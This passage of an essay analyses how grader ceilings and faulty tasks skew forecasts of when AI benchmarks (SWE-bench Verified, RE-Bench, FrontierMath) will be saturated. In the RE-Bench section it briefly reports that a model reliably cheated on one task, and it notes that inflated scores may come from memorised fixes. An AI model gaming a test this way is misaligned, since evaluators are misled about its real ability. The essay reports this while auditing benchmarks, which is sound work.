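| Cybench, simple | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench, best | 66% | December 2026 |

For the best scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, the 95% confidence interval for the date they reach 90% runs from October 2025 to September 2027. Pimpale and colleagues calculated it by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of their data. The interval has a longer tail on the late side. An uncertain ceiling would also produce such a tail, but every fit fixed the ceiling at 1, so the true uncertainty about the date is wider than this interval.

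The Cybench results show what the label-noise argument looks like when scores are low. In the simple scaffold, four models set records: 2.5%, 5%, 15% and finally 20% in October 2024. Fitting these directly against release date, which is a cruder method than theirs, gives:

| Ceiling L | Slope (per year) | Date for 50% | Date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.863 | Late August 2026 | March 2029 |
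| 92% | 0.870 | Late September 2026 | November 2030 |

The slope changes by less than 1%, as Epoch AI would expect when every score is far below the ceiling. But the 90% date moves by 20 months, because progress in this fit is slow and the last stretch below the ceiling takes a long time.

The choice of method matters at least as much. With the ceiling at 100%, the direct fit predicts a 90% score in March 2029, and the route through Elo predicts it in June 2027. The scores are also noisy. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a score of 20% means eight solved tasks and has a standard error of more than six percentage points.

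### What models went on to score

Setting the ceiling too high makes the predicted date for a high raw score too early, so this error can't explain why models reach a score sooner than predicted. If models reach the score later than predicted, the cause could be the ceiling or slow progress, and later scores can help to tell which.

In January 2026 the record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, which Claude Opus 4.5 had set on 24 November, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, There's AI For That's collection of companies' own figures. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted 87%. At the slope of the three-score fit, the six-point gap equals a delay of about three months.

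At that moment the ceiling looked like a good explanation. Anthropic's newest models were gaining between half a point and four points at each step, after earlier gains of 9 to 16, and Keenable described this as a flattening phase. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both came out in February with scores just under the record. Later that month OpenAI published its audit. A forecaster who went back to the three scores and lowered the ceiling would have matched the January record better:

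| Date | Observed record | Fit with L = 100% | Fit with L = 92% | Fit with L = 83.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 80.9% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 79.4% |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 81.3% |
| 1 September 2026 | 97.0% | 94.7% | 89.1% | 82.6% |

By April, scores had passed the two lower ceilings. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table of results from that month, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. Anthropic had not made that model generally available, but Claude Opus 4.7, at 87.6%, was also above 83.6%. In September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed three models above 96%, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%.

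The forecasts that set the ceiling at a perfect score did well. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around March 2026, and a model passed 90% about a month later. Epoch AI expected the benchmark to be solved in 2026, and by any reasonable definition it was. The shortfall in January came from a pause between strong releases, not from a ceiling at 83.6% or 92%.

Claude Opus 5's score of 97% doesn't show that the grader was sound. If the model solved all 418 tasks that the audit hadn't found faulty, it also passed about 67 of the 82 faulty ones. GPT-5.2 must have passed at least 31 of them. Some of the extra passes may come from better guesses about what the hidden tests check, and some of the tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers thought. But OpenAI had already found that leading models could reproduce original fixes from memory, and newer models may remember more of them.

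In that case the forecasts were right about the raw score partly because memorisation, a fault they did not account for, raised the ceiling for the models that set the records. The score of 97% is then much weaker evidence that AI can do 97% of such work in a project it has never seen. Epoch AI was once confident that the share of faulty tasks was relatively low, but its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

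Better scaffolds also raised scores. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a rise in its results across that date reflects both better models and better tools. A curve of scores over time can't separate these effects, but this doesn't matter for predicting the raw record score.

The forecasts for simple scaffolds were much too cautious. Pimpale and colleagues expected a model using their simple scaffold to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. In September 2026, Vals AI got 97.0% from Claude Opus 5 with Mini-SWE-agent, another deliberately small scaffold. The model used about 1.1 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, while Pimpale and colleagues had allowed up to 2 million. The scaffolds differ, so this isn't an exact test, but the forecast was at least 16 months late, and lowering the ceiling would have made it later still. The more likely cause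 is that they fitted their curves mostly to models from before companies began training them to reason at length, a problem they had warned about.

An earlier forecast erred the other way. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August, as tdko pointed out when the record stood at 75%. Going from 64% to 85% in five months requires a slope of about 2.8 a year, compared with 1.65 in the three-score fit. Models did pass 85% the next year, so the forecast was wrong about how fast scores would rise.

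The evidence on Cybench is indirect. Globaïa, using data from Stanford's AI Index 2026, reports that the best models scored between 66% and 93% on four agent benchmarks, one of them in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity benchmark may not be Cybench, but if it is, the forecast of 66% was about right or too low.

Epoch AI's forecast that FrontierMath would be solved in 2027 at the earliest was too late. By January 2026, all models together had solved 17 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems.

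The corrections may explain part of that jump, but a rough calculation suggests that they can't explain most of it. With a ceiling of 100% throughout, going from 17 of 48 to 97.6% in eight months takes a slope of about 6.5 a year. If faults had instead held the old version to a ceiling of 60%, the 17 solved problems would be 59% of what was attainable, and reaching 97.6% would still take a slope of about 5 a year, three times that of SWE-bench Verified. The 17 combines the successes of all the January models, so the best single model had to improve by more than this calculation assumes.

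The remaining forecast, that USAMO might soon follow AIME, gives no date, so later scores can't confirm or refute it. USAMO also leaves more room for grading errors. AIME answers are integers that can be checked against a key, but USAMO requires proofs that someone has to judge, and a judge who rejects valid but unusual arguments would lower the ceiling.

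## The RE-Bench step in the AI 2027 timelines model

One of the two methods in the AI 2027 timelines model starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench. Unlike SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, RE-Bench has no perfect score. Its tasks ask for the best solution that a person or an AI system can find, and nobody knows how good the best possible solution is, so the forecasters had to choose a ceiling themselves.

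### How RE-Bench is scored

METR built RE-Bench from seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as writing a program that trains a model or making existing code run faster. Each task comes with a starting solution that works but isn't very good. METR also has a strong reference solution for each task. The score shows how far a new solution gets from one to the other:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

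The starting solution therefore scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. If the starting program takes 100 seconds to run and the reference program takes 60, a program that takes 80 seconds scores 0.5 and one that takes 40 seconds scores 1.5. If the fastest possible program takes 30 seconds, the ceiling for this task is 1.75. If it takes 45 seconds, the ceiling is about 1.4. To determine the ceiling, someone would have to write the fastest possible program and prove that no program is faster.

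Such a ceiling would exist even if the grader made no mistakes. In a forecast it plays the same part as a grader ceiling.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the write-up of the AI 2027 timelines model, reports that the median human attempt scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, so most attempts still fell short of the reference solution after eight hours. About one attempt in ten scored above 1.22. The best AI result at the time was roughly 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

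The AI and human scores aren't strictly comparable. Claude's score used Best-of-K, which runs a model several times on a task and keeps the best result. Jurkovic guesses that this adds four to eight months of progress to the score. AI systems also rely more on the scoring program, which anyone taking the test can run while they work. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed its own estimates to the timelines model, notes that AI agents ran it 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

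Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks. A model can do well on Scaling Law Experiment by luck, and Best-of-K would then pick out the luckiest run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on Restricted MLM Architecture, and METR hadn't found a prompt that made it attempt the task honestly. Including these tasks could have raised the record score without any improvement in research engineering, and the curve would then have reached saturation too early.

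### Choosing a threshold and a ceiling

RE-Bench's makers estimated a range for each task's ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, which gave 1.67. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, which they thought was low enough to be attainable. A model also has to reach that score without costing more per task than a human would.

A score of 1.5 is higher than about 95% of human attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the best human would average roughly 1.5 over all the tasks. This is a judgement, because a single attempt can score above 1.5 through luck or because the task allows high scores, and neither shows that anyone could average 1.5.

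The average ceiling of 1.67 may not fit the five tasks they kept. Pimpale and colleagues, who don't mention dropping any tasks, got the same average, so it probably covers all seven. If the ceilings of the two dropped tasks average 2.0, the other five average only 1.54, barely above the threshold. If the two average 1.3, the other five average 1.82.

Lifland and Jurkovic made the forecast by fitting a logistic curve to the record scores over time, with a lower limit of 0. They didn't know the ceiling, so they drew it from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 "sometime in 2026".

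The AI 2027 forecasters don't explain why their distribution for the ceiling has a mean of 2.0 when the average estimated ceiling is 1.67. About 91% of the draws from that distribution are above 1.67. Epoch AI describes 1.5 as the low end of the estimated maximum average score. If that figure and the 1.67 come from the same ranges, the high end is about 1.84, and almost three-quarters of the draws are above 1.84.

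The high mean for the ceiling, 2.0, is also hard to reconcile with the AI 2027 forecasters' expectation that scoring much above 1.5 will be very difficult in practice. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0 is still rising at three-quarters of its maximum rate when it reaches 1.5.

### Does a change of 0.25 move the date by half a year?

Lifland and Jurkovic say that the choice of ceiling doesn't matter much, because changing it by 0.25 moves the saturation date by around half a year. A simplified fit with two scores can test this. Take the record of 0.6 in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and suppose that the record a year earlier was 0.2. The 0.2 is an invented figure, chosen so that a curve with a ceiling of 2.0 reaches 1.5 in 2026, as theirs does. The date formula then gives:

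| Ceiling L | ln( 1.5 / (L − 1.5) ) | Slope k (per year) | Date for 1.5 | Change from L = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.69 | 1.32 | Mid-June 2026 | Almost 2 months earlier |
| 2.0 | 1.10 | 1.35 | Early August 2026 | None |
| 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.40 | Late November 2026 | Almost 4 months later |
| 1.67 | 2.18 | 1.42 | Early February 2027 | 6 months later |
| 1.6 | 2.71 | 1.44 | Late May 2027 | Almost 10 months later |
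| 1.5 or lower | None | 1.47 or higher | Never | No limit |

The claim holds for ceilings near 2.0, where the effect is even smaller than claimed. Raising the ceiling from 2.0 to 2.25 brings the date forward by less than two months, and lowering it to 1.75 delays the date by less than four. A slower curve would be more sensitive, but even if the curve didn't reach 1.5 until the end of 2026, lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.75 would shift the date by less than five months.

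The claim fails at lower ceilings. Lowering the ceiling by 0.25 delays the saturation date by almost eight months if it starts at 1.85, and leaves no saturation date if it starts at 1.75. From the top of the table down to a ceiling of 1.6, the slope rises by only 9%, while the logarithm almost quadruples.

The average estimated ceiling, 1.67, lies in the sensitive range. Lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.67 delays the date by six months, to February 2027, so the rule of thumb is still roughly right there. If the ceiling drops another 0.17, to 1.5, the curve no longer gives a date.

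A ceiling of 1.5 is two standard deviations below the mean of the normal distribution, so about 2.3% of draws never reach the threshold. Another 3% fall between 1.5 and 1.6 and give dates after May 2027. In the two-score fit, the middle 80% of draws give dates from the start of June 2026, two months before the central date, to late January 2027, almost six months after it.

If the mean were 1.67 and the standard deviation stayed the same, about a quarter of the draws would never reach 1.5. The forecast would change from a date in 2026 to an even chance of saturation by February 2027 and a one-in-four chance that it never happens. The choice of mean therefore matters much more than the claim about half a year suggests.

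Lifland and Jurkovic caution that the 80% interval on their chart reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling and doesn't represent their overall view. The scores and the method are also uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67 and forecast a score of 1.0 around December 2026. The two-score fit with the same ceiling reaches 1.0 in early November 2025, 13 months earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the slower forecast was too cautious because of the data behind it.

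### The same number as a ceiling and as a threshold

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also uses a score of 1.5 for RE-Bench, but as the ceiling of its logistic curve. Its chart counts 1.5 as 100%, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.6 would appear as 40%. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so Epoch AI's curve can't reach saturation as AI 2027 defines it. On the same scale, the AI 2027 curve with a ceiling of 2.0 would level off at 133%.

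Epoch AI argues that the choice of ceiling has little effect because the benchmark isn't yet near saturation. Fitting a logistic curve with each ceiling to the two scores used above shows where that is true. The dates from these fits are not Epoch AI's.

| Score | Share of 1.5 | Date with a ceiling of 1.5 | Date with a ceiling of 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67% | Late November 2025 | Mid-October 2025 | 6 weeks |
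| 1.35 | 90% | Early December 2026 | Late April 2026 | 7 months |
| 1.425 | 95% | Early June 2027 | Mid-June 2026 | 12 months |
| 1.485 | 99% | Late July 2028 | Late July 2026 | 2 years |
| 1.5 | 100% | Never | Early August 2026 | No limit |

The two curves give nearly the same date for AI matching the reference solutions. Their dates for a score of 1.425 differ by a year, although both curves pass through the same two scores and 1.5 is the key number for both.

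Epoch AI can use a lower ceiling because it is forecasting what AI will be able to do by 2030, and even with that ceiling the curve reaches 99% in 2028. The AI 2027 model needs the date when AI reaches its RE-Bench threshold, because it adds the time for all the later steps to that date. If the model used Epoch AI's ceiling with its own threshold, the curve would never reach the threshold and the model would produce no date.

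Neither choice is clearly right. Epoch AI's ceiling is at the cautious end of the makers' estimates, while the AI 2027 mean is probably above the optimistic end. A ceiling of 1.67 with a threshold of 1.5 would have followed the makers' central estimate, but the forecast date would have been very sensitive to small errors. A threshold of 1.0 would have avoided most of this problem, but it would have marked a much weaker system, and the forecasters would have needed to estimate a longer period between that system and the end of their forecast.

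### titotal's critique and the reply

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Three of the objections concern the RE-Bench step.

One problem with the model's logistic curve is that the RE-Bench scores don't support it. When titotal fitted a logistic curve to the same data without fixing the ceiling in advance, the fitted ceiling was close to the scores already reached. titotal didn't believe this result either, but used it to show that the data can't determine the ceiling until scores have clearly passed the midpoint. The model's ceiling of 2.0 was therefore a guess.

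Eli Lifland replied, speaking also for Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 author. He accepted that they had guessed, or "estimated", but saw no reason to give weight to a curve that flattens at 0.5 when the reference solutions score 1.0. He is right about this. The median human attempt reaches 0.66 in eight hours, so more than half of those attempts beat the fitted ceiling. Human results give a lower limit for the ceiling that doesn't depend on AI scores, and most benchmarks in this field don't have one as clear. But human results only rule out low ceilings. They can't be used to choose between 1.6 and 2.25, and that choice moves the date by almost a year.

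titotal also objected to the test of sensitivity. Lifland and Jurkovic had tried ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, all well above the threshold, so the date was bound to change little. With a ceiling of 1.4, titotal pointed out, saturation would take an infinite amount of time. The arithmetic is correct. A ceiling of 1.4 is unlikely on the makers' own estimates, since it lies below the low end that Epoch AI cites, and the forecasters' distribution gives it or anything lower a chance of less than 1%. The objection has more force for ceilings between 1.5 and 1.7, which those estimates do allow and which the test left out.

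The remaining objection was that the fit didn't feed into the simulation. titotal read the code and found nothing in it that used the RE-Bench scores. Instead, the program drew the saturation date from a range that each forecaster had typed in:

| Source of the date | 80% range for saturation |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit, as titotal read it from the chart | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |
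| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, and called this a falsehood. That was wrong. The ranges were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal corrected the critique and apologised. titotal still held that a reader would come away thinking that the curve supplied the date.

Lifland agreed that the write-up should say more clearly that the forecasters had adjusted the result of the fit. He defended the adjustment and said he strongly favoured letting forecasters use intuition to correct a quantitative model when they estimate its inputs. For example, the write-up says that Lifland and Jurkovic expected the logistic curve to be slightly too fast because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

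Judgement can also account for risks that a fitted curve leaves out. Lifland's range implies a 10% chance of saturation after January 2031. Uncertainty about the ceiling alone gives a little over 2%, almost all from draws that never reach the threshold. His range allows for a lower ceiling, a slowdown in AI progress or a flaw in the benchmark. A forecaster who had used only the fitted curve would have been much too confident.

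Jurkovic's range is harder to defend. If we count from the start of 2025 and treat his range as lognormal, as he did, its median is in January 2026. That is earlier than the curve's date in the two-score fit, yet the only new evidence he and Lifland mention pointed to slower progress. His range also ends three months before the saturation date which that fit gives with a ceiling of 1.67, the makers' central estimate.

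A high ceiling can't explain the early end of either range. With no ceiling, the record in the two-score fit would triple every year and reach 1.5 in late December 2025, so a date in August or September 2025 requires faster growth than the scores showed. Allowing for faster growth may have been reasonable, given how often forecasts of AI benchmarks had been too slow, but it rests on a belief about AI progress rather than on the fit.

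titotal was right that the RE-Bench dates rest on the opinions of informed people who had looked at a curve. Those opinions are still evidence, but their strength depends on the forecasters' reasons and track records, not on how well a logistic curve fits the scores.

### How much the step mattered

The model forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, able to take over all its best engineer's coding. The forecasters estimated seven gaps between RE-Bench saturation and a superhuman coder, including the move to projects that take a person about a month, to large existing codebases, and to work without ready-made tests. They measured each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation then shortens the total because it assumes that AI will speed up AI research before then.

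| Forecaster | 80% range for saturation | Sum of the median gaps (months at the 2024 pace) | Median date for a superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 | 33 | 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 | 43 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 | 75 | 2032 |

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range for RE-Bench saturation, but their final forecasts are four years apart, so the difference must come from the steps after RE-Bench. Lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.67 delays saturation by about six months in the two-score fit, which is small by comparison.

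If the forecasters had used the fit directly, such a delay would have pushed back the final date by roughly the same amount, because the simulation starts crossing the gaps only when RE-Bench is saturated. The final date could have moved even further, because the model assumes that the growth of computing power halves from 2029, which slows any work delayed past that date.

With a ceiling below 1.5, the simulation would never have produced a superhuman coder. If the best possible average on RE-Bench were 1.4, for example, AI systems could score 1.39 and outperform nearly every human on every task, yet never reach saturation in the simulation. A limit of the tasks would have become a permanent limit on AI in the model. The forecasters kept this out of the results by entering their own dates.

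The ceiling also affects how capable a system must be to reach the threshold. Suppose each of the five tasks has a ceiling of 1.67 and a model scores 0.66, the median human result, on one of them. Even with the maximum on the other four, it averages only 1.47, which is below the threshold. If the ceilings are 2.0, it can reach the threshold by averaging 1.71 on the other four. A lower ceiling therefore means a later saturation date, but the system that saturates the benchmark is more evenly skilled and has less left to learn.

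Lifland used a version of this argument. He estimated that the saturating system would succeed about 60% of the time on tasks that take the best human eight hours, partly because the tasks leave less room for scores above 1.5 than below it. From this he estimated that the system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours. The model starts the next gap at this time horizon, which then grows to about a month of work.

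Using a ceiling of 1.67 delays saturation by six months. The median doubling time at that stage is three months, so the delay equals two doublings and would cancel out only if the saturating system's time horizon were four times as long. The simulation can't account for this because the forecasters set the saturation date and the time horizon separately, and neither depends on a ceiling.

titotal thought that the whole detour was unnecessary. METR had already measured the time horizons of current models, so the model could have started from the latest measurement instead of waiting for RE-Bench and guessing what the horizon would be by then. The forecasters' own figures show how this would work. They put the 80% horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025 and the doubling time at four and a half months. Getting from 15 minutes to two and a half hours takes 3.3 doublings, or about 15 months, which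 leads to the middle of 2026.

This date is close to the one from the logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0, but estimating it requires no ceiling. It is about half a year later than the middle of Jurkovic's range and half a year earlier than the middle of Lifland's, again counting from the start of 2025. Lifland accepted that the saturation dates and the time-horizon trend didn't match. He said it was plausible that RE-Bench shouldn't be in the model, and that it was partly left over from a version from before METR's time-horizon work.

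He had already revised other parts of the model in May 2025, which moved his median for this method from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added eight months, and new assumptions about the growth of the research workforce added four. None of the changes he lists concerns RE-Bench. Correcting the ceiling would have moved the median about as much as some of these changes did, but only if the fit had been connected to the simulation.

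The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, released a new timelines model in December 2025 that extrapolates METR's time horizons and has no RE-Bench step. A time horizon has no maximum, so the forecaster no longer has to pick a level at which the curve flattens. Faulty tasks can still distort the measured horizon. If 10% of the tasks at every length are impossible to pass, a system has to pass 89% of the sound ones to reach an 80% success rate, so its measured horizon is too short. If more than 20% are impossible, the system can't reach 80% at any length.

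## Correcting for a grader ceiling

The most direct way to deal with a grader ceiling is to repair the faulty items and score the models again. In 2026 Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. The repair raised scores so much that a forecast based on the old scores, with the ceiling set at 100%, gives a date half a year too late.

### How the errors came to light

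When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, models solved less than 2% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the benchmark's makers estimated at the time that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer in the key or a fault in the answer-checking script. By October 2025 they knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but they assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

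Two more faults turned up in January 2026, during tests on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The first was in the grader. Epoch AI regraded the models' saved answers, and GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 were each credited with one more problem. The second was in the wording of a problem, and regrading could not fix it because the models had answered a different question. Epoch AI corrected the wording and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. Models that had scored 10% or less kept their old scores, even if they could have solved the corrected problem. One problem in 48 is about two percentage points, which is a large difference for a model that scores 6%.

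A public sample problem had a similar mistake. Several models correctly solved the problem as printed, but its writer had meant to pose a different one.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these counts:

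| Part | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Scores normally count only the private problems. Tier 4 had 48 of these in version 1 and has 41 in version 2. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were private, 40% of the private problems in version 1 were faulty.

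A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so checking them all by hand takes a lot of specialist time. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a consultancy's blog, reports that early human reviewers found errors in about one in twenty problems and that the much higher figure came from the AI-assisted audit. Few known errors are therefore weak evidence that a hard benchmark has few errors overall.

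The audit also came late for forecasters, because it required AI that could follow the mathematics, and by the time such AI existed the benchmark was close to saturation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced both the 42% figure and an 88% score by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the repaired Tier 4.

### The same models on both versions

Four systems have Tier 4 scores on both versions. Dividing a version 1 score by 60% should give roughly the version 2 score if the grader never accepted an answer to a faulty problem and the repaired problems are about as hard as the rest.

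| System | Version 1 | Version 1 divided by 60% | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 59% | 73% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 80% | 76% |

The first two version 1 scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The matching version 2 scores are in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Digital Applied collected the other two pairs from several places, so those pairs are less reliable. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 on version 2.

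Dividing the version 1 scores by the ceiling predicts the version 2 scores well for three of the systems, but the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 14 points too low. An error of that size isn't surprising with so few problems. The standard error of GPT-5.5's version 2 score is about 7 points, and its version 1 score has a similar standard error, which the division raises to almost 12. All four scores rose from version 1 to version 2 and the order stayed the same, so the faults had mostly caused good answers to lose marks.

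OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in version 1 of Tier 4. A model trained on those solutions could have matched wrong entries in the key, which would have raised its ceiling above 60%. But two OpenAI models scored lower on those 28 problems than on the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, with 52% against 42%, but neither this gap nor its Tier 4 gap was statistically significant. Lucky guesses are rare because most of the answers are large integers or complicated expressions.

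### What repeated attempts could reach

In October 2025, before anyone knew about most of the errors, Epoch AI tried to find out how much of FrontierMath the models of the day could solve at all. It ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3 32 times and counted the problems that the model had solved at least once:

| Runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
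| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

There is some evidence from other benchmarks that this share rises by a constant amount with each doubling of the number of runs, which would eventually bring it close to 100%. Here each doubling added about one percentage point less than the one before, and Epoch AI expected the share to level off below 50%. Across all 127 runs it had from various models, 165 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. Allowing generously for more runs, Epoch AI put the limit at 70%. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 points to errors in the benchmark and 20 to problems that were too hard.

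With an error rate of 43%, about 57% of the problems were sound, which happens to be the share that the models had already solved. If the models could get no marks for faulty problems, they had together solved every sound problem by October 2025. More plausibly, some of the 165 solved problems were faulty ones on which a model had found the expected answer, and about as many sound problems were still unsolved. If there were 30 of each, 95 of the 125 unsolved problems were faulty, and much of the apparent limit on the models' performance was due to errors in the benchmark.

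The same article notes that Epoch AI projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026. On version 1, a model could have reached 70% only by getting credit for about a third of the faulty problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro's record score was 50%. On version 2, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June, so whether the forecast came true depends on which version is used to judge it.

### Refitting the Tier 4 forecast

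The table below shows how much the right ceiling would have helped a forecaster who had only the version 1 scores. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. Each date in the table comes from a logistic curve through these two scores, both dated to the first of the month. It is the date when the curve reaches 95% of the attainable score, which is a raw score of 95% in the first row and 57% in the last.

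| Ceiling L | Log-odds of 5% | Log-odds of 48% | Slope (per year) | Date for 95% of the attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2.94 | −0.08 | 3.4 | Mid-March 2027 |
| 90% | −2.83 | 0.13 | 3.6 | Mid-February 2027 |
| 67% | −2.51 | 0.94 | 4.2 | Late October 2026 |
| 60% | −2.40 | 1.39 | 4.5 | Early September 2026 |

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on version 2, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. The curve with a 60% ceiling reaches 95% of the attainable score in the same month, and the curve with a 100% ceiling reaches that level six months later. On 12 June, the curve with the 60% ceiling was at 87% of the attainable score, one percentage point below Claude Fable 5's result on version 2.

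Correcting for the 10% error rate that Epoch AI had assumed in October 2025 would have removed only one of the six months. Using the May notice that a third of the problems were faulty would have removed almost five. So a forecaster could have made most of the correction without the final audit, but only with a roughly accurate error rate.

The ceiling of 60% also gives a steadier forecast. In January 2026 the record was 31%, set by GPT-5.2 Pro. With a ceiling of 60%, a curve through 5% and 31% reaches 95% of the attainable score in mid-September 2026, within two weeks of the forecast from the May score. With a ceiling of 100%, the forecast date moves from mid-January 2027 with the January score to mid-March 2027 with the May score, as expected when the ceiling is set too high.

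This agreement is partly luck. Two scores determine the curve exactly, leaving no data to test it. If the May system had solved three more or three fewer of the 48 problems, the date with a ceiling of 60% would have been anywhere from mid-June to mid-November 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the range is late January to mid-May 2027. The two ranges don't overlap, so the ceiling still matters more than an error of three problems.

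The launch score is uncertain too. AI World gives 6.3% for the best model, o4-mini, and using that score would move the September date about nine days later.

The scores also come from very different systems. Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% without the limits on computing power that applied to the other systems. The curve describes version 1, whereas GPT-6 Astra was tested on version 2, which omitted seven problems that were hard to repair or otherwise unsuitable. The corrected problems may be easier or harder than those that were sound from the start. The correction's biggest advantage is hindsight, because nobody could have entered 60% with any confidence before June 2026.

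### Dividing out the error rate

Old scores don't become worthless when a benchmark turns out to be faulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts 264 models on a single scale using their scores on 59 benchmarks, still includes version 1 of FrontierMath. It uses the formula of Ho and colleagues, which makes a score a sigmoid of α(C − D). Solving it for the model's capability C gives

C = D + (1/α) × ln( y / (1 − y) )

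where y is the score, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. If wrong answer keys hold y down, the fit makes the model look weaker or the benchmark look harder than it is.

Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI therefore corrects the scores for guessing and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, rescales them so that the highest possible score counts as 1. Version 1 of FrontierMath has error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, so a score of 50% becomes 50/57, or 88%, on Tiers 1–3 and 50/60, or 83%, on Tier 4. If a model has scores on both versions 1 and 2, Epoch AI uses only the version 2 score in the fit.

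The correction is much larger for high scores than for low ones:

| Raw score on Tier 4 | Rescaled score | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | −2.94 | −2.40 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 50% | −0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 83% | 0.00 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 57% | 95% | 0.28 | 2.94 | 2.66 |

The correction raises the log-odds of high scores more than those of low scores, so ignoring the errors would mainly underrate the strongest models, which are the ones forecasters care about. If every score's log-odds rose by the same amount, the fit could absorb the change by lowering the benchmark's difficulty, and the models would keep their places on the scale.

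Dividing a raw score by 1 − e, where e is the error rate, assumes that the grader rejects every good answer to a faulty item. If the grader accepts a quarter of them and e is 40%, the ceiling is 70% rather than 60%, and a raw score of 50% is 71% of the attainable score instead of 83%. The grader may have accepted some of these answers on Tiers 1–3, where GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on version 1 rescales to 88%. That is one point above Claude Fable 5's score on version 2, although Fable 5 is the later model and led the rankings. If GPT-5.4 Pro got credit for a tenth of the faulty problems, its rescaled score falls to 82%.

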